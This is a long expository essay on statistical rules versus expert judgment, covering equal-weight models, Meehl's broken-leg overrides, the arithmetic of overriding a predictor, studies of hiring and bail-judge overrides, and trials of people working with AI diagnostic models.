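Equal weights do well because changing the weights usually changes the predictions very little. If two facts, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated, a formula that counts *X* twice as heavily as *Y* produces predictions that correlate .80 with those of a formula that does the reverse. If *X* and *Y* correlate at .50, the predictions correlate at .93. Decision researchers call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy falls off slowly as the weights move away from the best ones. The formula also doesn't have to match the real relationship exactly. The experimenters set the value of each ellipse by multiplying its features in pairs, yet the sum of the features correlated .97 with that value.

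Chance misleads regression more easily when there are few cases, and Dawes suggests that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. The two grade studies had 90 students and ten cues, or nine cases per cue, and equal weights won. With 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 cases per score, regression won easily. So equal weights are a good choice when data are scarce, but regression can do better when data are plentiful. Grove and Meehl also found that regression and similar methods worked best in the 136 studies, while simple sums of raw scores did less well. Raw sums are a harsher test of equal weights than Dawes's method, which standardizes the cues before adding them.

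### Observing well and combining badly

Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists also shows that experts can notice useful information but fail to combine it well. As Dawes describes it, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had lived. The correlations were all close to zero, and some ran in the wrong direction. But a regression using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

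The comparison slightly favored the regression, because the doctors were rating severity rather than forecasting survival, and the regression's weights were fitted to the survival times themselves. Still, the regression's only inputs were the doctors' own observations. The doctors had seen signs of how long each patient would live, but lost that information when they formed an overall opinion.

Dawes sees a similar division in chess. A grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which moves are worth considering.

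An organization can divide the work between experts and a formula even if it has no record of outcomes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides called in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and had the ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points alone. Weighting the ratings equally identified a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the old one and less likely to cause serious injury. The city adopted it. The case shows how a formula can keep a dispute over values separate from a dispute over facts, but it can't show that the formula was more accurate than anyone, because the city was making a choice and not a forecast.

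### Why experience does not correct the errors

Practice should help people find better weights, but many professionals learn the results of their predictions late or not at all. Goldberg mentions a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who hears only now and then what became of a caller. Dawes points out that a graduate school that wants to admit people who will flourish in their profession can't check its choices until about 20 years after those people finish their doctorates.

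Fast feedback is not enough either, as the failed attempt to train judges on MMPI profiles showed. Grove and Meehl call the evidence on feedback conflicting. Where feedback helped, it brought the weaker judges closer to the better ones but did not lift the better ones above the formula. One difficulty is that a single outcome carries little information. If a man with a 30 percent risk of breaking parole does break it, the board can't tell whether it underestimated his risk or he was one of the expected 30 in 100. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens model studies, that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue goes with the outcome, which is close to giving people the rule.

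Professionals also see a skewed sample of cases. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers whose ratings predicted nothing still had a good record, because about three quarters of the people released got through their first year. The interviewers couldn't tell whether they had chosen well without knowing how the people they turned down would have done. If three quarters of those people would also have succeeded, the interviewers' choices did not improve the success rate.

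Memory skews the sample further. Dawes notes that people easily recall striking exceptions to a formula, such as someone with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate, and one vivid case can influence them more than statistics on hundreds of others. Once people know how a case ended, they also tend to believe they saw it coming. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions about their own patients and score them later. They would then find their failures as easily as their successes, and learn how they compare with the formula.

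Some predictions help make themselves come true. Dawes imagines a waiter who decides that a group of diners will tip badly, gives them less attention and gets a small tip, which seems to prove him right. An admissions officer may likewise take credit for a student's success when much of it came from the teaching.

A formula can have the same problem. One based on the waiter's records would link the same sort of diner with small tips, because those diners really did tip less. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, endorses a related criticism of risk scores in sentencing. The scores estimate the chance that someone will reoffend under current conditions, but a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how a given sentence would change that chance. Self-fulfilling predictions and skewed samples therefore explain why experts are so confident, and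 why they don't improve, better than they explain why a formula beats them.

According to the notebook, other experiments show that people often judge very well in everyday life with quick rules of thumb, which is hard to reconcile with experts losing to simple sums. The notebook lists several possible explanations, with no conclusion about which is right. One is that expert judgment may be about as good as a human brain can manage with limited time and information. Everyday judgment may also benefit from quick feedback, since someone who misjudges the speed of a car while crossing the road finds out at once.

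### Why scoring on average favors the rule

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues, without relying on psychology, that statistical rules win "almost by definition" when researchers judge predictions by their average performance.

His derivation starts with *N* people. Each has recorded data, *x*, and an outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster makes a prediction, *p*, for each person, and a scoring function chosen in advance, *S*(*p*, *y*), gives the penalty for each prediction. The forecaster wants the lowest average penalty.

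People with the same recorded data must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to tell them apart. We can therefore sort everyone into groups with identical data. If *n* people are in a group and the event happens to a share *q* of them, that group adds this much to the average penalty:

(*n*/*N*) × [*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)]

The prediction for one group doesn't affect the others, so the forecaster can minimize each group's penalty separately. Apart from the prediction, the bracket contains only the scoring function and *q*, so for a given scoring function, the best prediction depends only on *q*, the outcome rate among people with the same data. Under the Brier score, the best prediction is *q*.

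Suppose 100 parolees have identical files and 30 of them will break parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them will be right 70 times. A board member who picks out 30 likely violators by instinct, with no information to separate them, will be right on average about 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in total. Judging each case individually makes the forecasts worse here unless the board member knows something that isn't in the files.

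The derivation sets a limit on what anyone can achieve with the recorded data, but it does not guarantee that a rule will reach that limit. Nobody knows the outcome rates in advance, and the groups are usually too small to measure them. Burgess's 21 factors, scored as present or absent, allow more than two million combinations, but he studied only 3,000 men. A practical rule therefore has to estimate the rates with a shortcut, such as adding up points. Recht warns that such a rule can do badly if it uses too many facts, too few or the wrong ones.

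The derivation doesn't imply that experts must lose. An expert who knew the outcome rates and stuck to them would match the best possible rule. With the extra information they usually had, experts could even have beaten any rule limited to the recorded data. The definitions can't explain why they rarely did, but inconsistency and poor weighting of the information can.

### Is the contest rigged?

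Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" because the choice of measure already determines which method is best, a problem he terms "metrical determinism". He writes that a decision's effect on the individual matters more to that person than its average effect, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits the scores leave out.

The psychologist Gordon Allport had made a similar objection in 1942. Even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, any one of them is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the causes in his own life. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply that if every patient were unique in this sense, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

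Grove and Meehl answer with two examples. In the first, a patient considering an operation asks how often it works and how many people die from it. Few patients would be satisfied if the surgeon replied that they were unique and that percentages did not apply to them. In the second, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette but lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner will play only once, so he has no average to care about, but he obviously has reason to choose the revolver with one bullet.

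These replies seem right, at least about prediction. When we don't know which group we will end up in, the rate is the best guide we have. A hospital or parole board has even more reason to care about the rate, because it decides thousands of cases and can use the error rate to estimate how many people it will misjudge.

It is less clear which rate a person should use. The example was Meehl, then 75, whose estimated chance of dying within a year rose when his damaged heart valve was counted, fell with his daily five-mile walk, and rose again with another heart problem. Each figure was correct for some group of men. A patient can reasonably object that a published rate comes from people unlike him, but he then needs a rate for people more like him.

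Recht's objection is stronger when applied to decisions. Someone has to choose which outcome to score and how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake, and a method can score well while ignoring things that matter. A judge who shows mercy to a man with a high risk score may agree with the forecast but value something the score doesn't measure, and it would be unfair to count that as an error. But in most of the studies, the experts were trying to predict the same outcome as the rule, so a difference in values doesn't excuse their being less accurate.

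### Conditions for the argument

Recht's argument applies only to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a man will break parole. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. A therapist working out what is troubling a patient, and what to say next, has no short list of outcomes to score.

The data must also be machine-readable, though an expert may still have to supply them, for example by observing and recording a patient's expression. This condition rules out less than it did in 1954 because large language models can now process detailed health records, but AI advice may not meet Recht's other conditions.

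Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy fades, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl argued that change also affects experts, whose intuitions come from past training and cases too. They knew of no general finding on how quickly formulas go out of date, and recommended checking them every few years, or sooner after a major change such as a new probation law.

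## When overriding a better predictor pays

Even an up-to-date rule omits some facts, and sometimes an omitted fact decides the case. In Meehl's 1954 example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the movies. It gives Professor X a .84 probability of going on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would override the equation and predict that he will stay home.

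Grove and Meehl take such broken-leg cases seriously. Any one of the facts behind them may be too rare to put in an equation, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable number of people. Grove and Meehl also explain that the example is so convincing because it relies on two near-certainties. Anyone who looks at the professor can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast can't get around.

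Most reasons for an override are less likely to be true, and less decisive if they are. Suppose a parole board hears that a prisoner with a good score plans to rejoin his old gang. Suppose also that such reports are true 70 percent of the time, that 60 percent of men who rejoin a gang break parole, and that 20 percent of other men with this score break it. The chance that this man will break parole is then .7 × .6 + .3 × .2, or 48 percent. The rule's prediction of success is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the report is probably true and most men who rejoin a gang break parole.

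### The arithmetic of overrides

When there are only two possible outcomes, each override either corrects a wrong prediction or replaces a right one with a wrong one. If someone overrides *m* of a rule's predictions and *w* of those were wrong, the number of correct predictions changes by *w* − (*m* − *w*), or 2*w* − *m*. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

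Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and two people work with it. One overrides it often and the other rarely.

| | Rule alone | Frequent overrides | Rare overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions overridden | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong predictions corrected | 0 | 60 | 21 |
| Right predictions spoiled | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Correct in the end | 800 | 770 | 812 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 81.2% |

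The person who overrides more often is skilled at spotting the rule's errors. The rule is wrong in 20 percent of all cases but in 40 percent of the ones she picks, so she finds errors at twice the rate of someone choosing at random. She also corrects almost three times as many errors as her colleague. But she still makes the predictions worse, because the rule is right in the other 60 percent of the cases she overrides.

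The more accurate the rule, the more skill an override requires. To break even against a rule that is right 80 percent of the time, a person has to pick out cases where its errors are two and a half times as common as usual. If the rule is right 95 percent of the time, its errors in those cases must be ten times as common.

A doctor's overrides of a rule help only if she is right in more of the overridden cases than the rule was. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it isn't enough for the rule to be wrong in over half of those cases, because she may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

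When one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold rises for one kind of override and falls for the other. Suppose again that a parole board counts one violation as three times as bad as holding a man needlessly. The board detains 40 men whom the rule would have released, and 12 of them would have broken parole. These overrides are wrong 70 percent of the time, but they are still worthwhile, because the 12 violations they prevent count for 36 on the board's scale and the 28 needless detentions count for only 28. Overrides of this kind are worthwhile whenever more than one in four of the detained men would have broken parole.

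Suppose the board releases 40 men whom the rule would have detained, and 28 of them keep their parole. These overrides are right 70 percent of the time, but if each violation counts three times as much as a success, the 12 violations outweigh the 28 successes by 36 to 28. The overrides would do more good than harm only if more than 75 percent of them were right.

If the rule's designers have already set its cutoff at a risk of one in four, the seriousness of violations is no longer a reason to override it. The board then needs evidence that this man's risk is on the other side of the cutoff from the rule's estimate.

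### Do experts' overrides tend to be wrong?

Grove and Meehl thought the studies comparing experts with rules already showed that experts tend to be wrong when they override a rule. When an expert and a rule agree, they are right equally often. So if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the rule, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show that they aren't.

The logic is sound for disagreements in general, and a formula shows how much it proves. If the expert and the rule disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the expert is right in a share *h* of those, then:

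Expert's accuracy − rule's accuracy = *d* × (2*h* − 1)

When the expert and the rule are equally accurate, *h* is exactly one half, and the expert's disagreements help as often as they hurt. Of the 136 studies, 64 were near ties, which could mean a gap in hit rates of almost ten percentage points either way. If the expert and the rule disagreed in 30 percent of cases, the expert could then have been right in anywhere from a third to two thirds of the disagreements. So the conclusion fits the 64 other studies, which the rule clearly won, but in a typical near tie the expert's disagreements did about as much good as harm.

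A second difficulty is that the experts had usually made their predictions without seeing the rule's, so most of these disagreements were not overrides. Even an expert with no special fact in mind will often disagree with a rule, because he weighs the same facts differently or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this, and suggest that such disagreements may hide a smaller number of good overrides.

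Suppose an expert disagrees with a rule in 300 cases. In 260 of them he has only weighed the evidence differently, and he is right in 100. In the other 40 he has noticed something like a broken leg, and he is right in 28. Overall he is right in 128 cases and the rule is right in 172, so he loses by 44. But he gained 16 cases by overriding the rule in those 40. If he had followed it there and changed nothing else, he would have lost by 60.

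The expert would do best to accept the rule's answer in the 260 ordinary cases and override it in the other 40. Grove and Meehl recommend something close to this. They would teach clinicians that the equation generally does better than they do, but that they can occasionally improve on it if they set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they called this a very important research question and knew of no study that had addressed it.

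### Experts who saw the rule's answer

The closest evidence at the time came from experiments in which experts could see the rule's answer when making their judgments. When Goldberg tried this with judges of MMPI profiles, they became more accurate, but they would have done better by always copying the rule. Leli and Filskov ran the best-known experiment of this kind, a small one reported in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (1984). They gave psychologists the intelligence test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. The rule compared each person's IQ with the level expected from their education and from their occupation.

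Five experienced clinicians and five interns judged all 24 cases unaided. They then judged the cases again with the rule's score and verdict printed on each sheet, along with instructions for using them. The researchers told them that the rule had been highly accurate in the past.

| | Healthy people identified (of 12) | Impaired people identified (of 12) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 11 | 9 | 83% |
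| Interns alone | 9 | 6 | 63% |
| Interns shown the rule | 10 | 6 | 67% |
| Clinicians alone | 6 | 8 | 58% |
| Clinicians shown the rule | 11 | 7 | 75% |

The rule helped the clinicians a lot, almost entirely because they misdiagnosed fewer healthy people as having brain damage. They still fell short of the rule's 83 percent accuracy, which they could have matched by always following it.

The gap between 83 and 75 percent was only two cases out of 24 and was not statistically significant. The scoring also put the psychologists at a disadvantage, because a group got credit for a case only if at least four of its five members gave the right answer. Individually, two of the five clinicians matched the rule once they had seen it, and a third beat it by one case. The experiment supports Leli and Filskov's advice to rely heavily on a valid rule, but it can't show that experienced clinicians who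 see a rule's answer will do worse than the rule.

### Overrides in hiring

Much larger studies have since examined overrides in real decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms hiring for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms constantly struggled to keep workers. They paid for several weeks of training, but half of those who left did so within about 99 days. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire anyone.

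The test was useful even though managers could ignore it. After a location adopted it, new workers stayed about 25 percent longer, adjusting for location and hiring date. The researchers then looked at 445 managers who made 91,000 hires with the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better color. On average, managers made 22 percent of the maximum number of exceptions possible with the same applicants.

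Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers hired stayed about 6 percent less time. This was true even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

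Some managers may have been right to pass over green applicants because the ones they saw happened to be unusually weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than reds chosen first, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4 percent longer than yellows chosen first, which could easily be chance. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so there is no sign that they were giving up some length of service for faster workers.

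The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, that hire would wrongly count as an exception. The results were similar when limited to groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

Comparing managers also can't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made few exceptions may have chosen them well, like the person in the earlier example who overrode 30 predictions. These managers had little chance to learn from experience because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs or those that require teamwork.

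### Overrides in bail decisions

Bail judges decide whether to release people who are awaiting trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these decisions in one city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm added up points for a defendant's age, criminal record, current charges and similar facts, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

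To tell whether these overrides helped, the researchers had to solve two problems. The first was that judges differ in how cautious they are, so a lenient judge may release someone against the algorithm's advice even if she agrees about the risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if she had released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct then had to come from whom the judge released, not how many.

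The second problem was that nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. Here the researchers relied on judges' rotating shifts, which made it close to random who saw which defendant. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their results show roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if judges released the entire group. They repeated this for different risk scores to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

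An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 69 percent of the judges (standard error 14 points) would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

About 15.9 percent of the people the judges released later missed court or were arrested. If the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7 percent. The people they detained therefore seem to have been less risky, on average, than the people they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

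These results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges probably weren't sacrificing one goal for another. The results were also similar for defendants of different races and ages. A more sophisticated algorithm, built from the same information, would have beaten 95 percent of the judges.

The 10 percent figure is less certain than the overall pattern. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. But the differences between judges do not seem to be due to luck. Judges' performance on the earlier half of their cases correlated .64 with their performance on the later half, after an adjustment for statistical noise.

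### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others and had no more experience. They also did not differ noticeably in gender, race, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background fact that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only those facts, much as Goldberg had modeled his psychologists. Following either model would have led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly worse than the algorithm's. But the better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference in the groups' performance therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm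 lacked.

Some of that information was in the report judges read before each hearing, which included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from the pretrial services officer. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was much use for judging risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by the officer for a particular concern, although both did predict misconduct.

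The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Their decisions matched their answers. The weaker judges relied more on cash bail, and the better ones more often ordered supervision or set conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

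Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive, and part of it may have another explanation. A judge who orders treatment or supervision may prevent misconduct. If so, some of the better judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did, not from predicting it more accurately. That would still be a good reason to give those judges discretion, but it would be weaker evidence that they can spot the algorithm's mistakes.

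Other research cited in the bail study is also mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, or because they are too sure of themselves when they treat their own families.

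### Can a person and a machine beat both?

The best bail judges seem to have achieved complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. A machine can improve a person's decisions without meeting this standard. The hiring test helped managers choose workers who stayed longer, but they might have done better still by following it more closely.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did about 0.64 of a standard deviation better than people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed signs of a gain.

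Whether combining people with an AI improved accuracy depended most on which was more accurate alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was. In one experiment on recognizing birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

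This pattern arises partly because people who are good at a task are more likely to notice when the AI is wrong. The AI was right about three quarters of the time on fake reviews, and people who were barely better than a coin toss at spotting them had little basis for choosing which of its answers to reject.

Human judgment can be more accurate than a weak algorithm. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk assessment with a bail recommendation in some cases but not others. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a later analysis of the trial, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Following them automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't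 need it.

The Wisconsin analysis tested something different from the study by Angelova and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. It tested the recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. An algorithm with good risk scores and a badly chosen cutoff could therefore do well in their test and poorly in the Wisconsin one. The places and algorithms were different too. A court that is thinking of following an algorithm automatically needs to test both the ranking of defendants and the cutoff.

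Recommendations can also influence judges without improving their forecasts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. These results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if it goes badly. We therefore can't infer how often people disagree with a machine from how often they override it.

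Some medical trials of language models have also tested the AI by itself. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then a leading model, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those using only conventional resources. Access to the model hardly improved the doctors' work, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

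In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap among members of the public. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

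Few of these failures were overrides in the usual sense. People often left out important symptoms when they described the problem, so the model had less information than when it was tested alone. They also had trouble picking the right suggestion from several. A person can therefore make a good predictor less accurate before it answers, by choosing what to tell it.

Both trials used written cases that gave the AI every relevant fact, already organized. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, and may notice something that never reaches the record. The scores for AI alone measure reasoning from a complete description, and they probably overstate how well it would do at a bedside without someone to gather the information.

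### When people add information and when they add noise

The clearest way for a person to improve on a predictor is to use a fact it lacks. The fact has to be reliable and strongly related to the outcome, as the professor's cast was. A study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues fits this pattern. On average, AI predictions made the radiologists' decisions more accurate only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

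People tend to add noise when they reconsider facts the predictor already uses. The bail algorithm's inputs included whether a defendant was on probation or parole, yet both groups of judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release such defendants than others with the same risk score. When the researchers modeled how judges used these facts, the resulting decisions were slightly worse than the algorithm's. An adjustment like this could in principle be right, because a simple points system can give a fact too little weight.

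Inconsistency did more damage than systematic errors of this kind. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm. Their predictable use of the algorithm's inputs explains about 0.7 points of this increase, and including the other information in the pretrial report brings the explained total to 1.0. The remaining 2.5 points come from decisions that even a model of the judges' own habits could not predict. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest most of the loss came from treating similar defendants differently for reasons unrelated to risk.

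Someone who wants to override a better predictor should therefore be able to name the fact that justifies the override and explain why the predictor hasn't accounted for it. A feeling that the prediction is wrong may reflect real knowledge, but for the bail judges it often didn't. The only way to tell whether overrides help is to record each one with its reason and compare the results with what the predictor would have achieved.

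Good overrides are rare, so one person's record builds up slowly. Someone who is right only half the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 8 of 12 overrides right, so that record is weak evidence of skill. The chance of getting at least 21 of 30 right is about one in 50. An organization can learn faster by pooling overrides that staff made for the same reason, though some outcomes, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released, stay unknown.

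If one kind of override keeps proving right, the organization can add the fact behind it to the predictor. Grove and Meehl suggested improving formulas this way, using the information that clinicians say they used when they beat the formula. The predictor can then use the fact consistently, and people no longer need to override it for that reason. People still have to judge facts too unusual to have a record of their own, based on how certain each fact is and how clearly it settles the outcome.

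## Why professionals kept trusting their own judgment

An organization can score its staff's overrides of a rule only if they use one, and most professionals have not. Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that, after 66 years of findings in favor of rules, most were still combining the evidence in their heads. Fokkema, Smits and colleagues wrote in *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* (2015) that clinicians still did not widely use statistical methods. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues describe the same pattern in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (2020), both in hiring and in college admissions, where schools advertise that they weigh hardship and community service holistically.

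These are general statements rather than counts. Neal and Grisso (2014), who asked forensic clinicians about the structured tools they used, noted that little was known about whether such tools had become standard practice. In the courts, the main problem is that judges can ignore the tools. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of places with pretrial risk tools treat the recommendations as advice, and that judges frequently ignore them.

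Rules did take hold in some fields. Grove and Meehl write that when an insurance company's examining physician disagrees with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the finding. Lenders have adopted rules too. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites Upstart, which claims to fully automate more than 75 percent of its loan decisions. In medicine, the best-known success is the Apgar score. Staff rate a newborn from 0 to 2 on each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, then add up the scores.

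Insurers and lenders differ from parole boards and clinics in ways that probably matter. They lose money when their predictions are wrong, and the losses appear in their accounts. Their outcomes are easy to record, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. The company also chooses the method, so a loan officer can't decide to use his own judgment instead. The Apgar score probably spread for a different reason. It takes very little time, and a trained person still examines the baby and decides on treatment, so nobody has to give up work they value.

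### Seventeen objections

Grove and Meehl collected 17 common objections to statistical prediction and answered each one. They fall into five groups:

| Subject | Number | Examples | Grove and Meehl's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the methods work | 5 | The important facts are qualitative; probabilities are only estimates | People can code qualitative facts, and experts' predictions are estimates too |
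| The evidence | 3 | The results don't apply to me; the clinicians needed better feedback | Nobody can claim to be an exception without a track record |
| Practical use | 4 | My clinic has no formula; formulas cost too much or go out of date | Borrow or build one, and count its hits and misses |
| The individual | 2 | Averages are irrelevant to a unique person | When nobody knows the outcome, the rate is the best guide |
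| The purpose of the work | 3 | We want to understand people or change them, not predict what they will do | Choosing how to help someone already requires a prediction |

Grove and Meehl considered most of these objections confused, and several do have short answers. If a clinician says the studies don't apply to her, they ask her to suppose that 20 studies test five clinicians each, and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula. Without a record of her own, she would need a good reason to place herself in the top 1 percent. The odds were better for bail judges, but seniority didn't predict which judges would improve on the algorithm.

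The objection that statistical prediction costs too much is sometimes right. In 1996 an automated report on an MMPI profile cost about $30, which would pay for an hour of a clinician's time, and most clinicians needed only 10 to 40 minutes to read a profile. If they read it as accurately as the computer did, they were the cheaper choice. But a formula can also be much cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

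Clinicians also objected that they already used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that when a formula favors an applicant and the committee doesn't, the school can't both admit and reject him. That is true of the final decision, but people can combine the methods before then. In one approach that Meijer and colleagues describe, an interviewer rates each candidate overall and the formula counts that rating as one more score. Adding the rating generally doesn't improve predictions, or worsen them unless it gets a heavy weight, but it gives the interviewer a greater sense of control.

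### Can statistics apply to one person?

Allport's objection about individuals is more serious. It has three steps:

1. An 80 percent recovery rate describes a group of patients.
2. This patient is not a group, and whether she recovers depends on causes in her own life.
3. So the rate is no guide to whether she will recover.

Both premises are true, but as in the Russian roulette example, the conclusion follows only if someone knows those causes well enough to predict better than the rate alone, and clinicians can seldom claim to know them that well.

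Grove and Meehl accept that it is hard to choose which group's rate to apply to a patient, a real difficulty known as the reference-class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with an illness recover, but 10 of the 20 who share a particular patient's age and symptoms do. The 30 percent rate is precise but doesn't account for her age and symptoms. The 50 percent rate does, but with only 20 patients the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Matching patients on more facts would shrink the group further, soon leaving almost nobody to count.

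There is no agreed way to choose a reference class, so two sound statistical tables can give the same person different risks. Someone near a cutoff might go free under one and stay in jail under the other. But this is no reason to prefer clinical judgment, because a doctor who compares a patient with others he remembers has also chosen a reference class. His is probably small, and he may not be able to explain how he chose it.

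### Will the formula work here?

Many clinicians worried that a formula from elsewhere would not suit their own patients:

1. Tests of a formula show how accurate it is for the people in those tests.
2. My patients may be different.
3. So I should rely on my own judgment of my patients.

Grove and Meehl reply that a formula can lose some accuracy in a new clinic and still beat the clinicians there. If it does 20 percent better than clinicians in several studies, a loss of 10 percent would probably still leave it ahead. The clinic's staff also learned from other patients in other places, so their judgment may not transfer well either.

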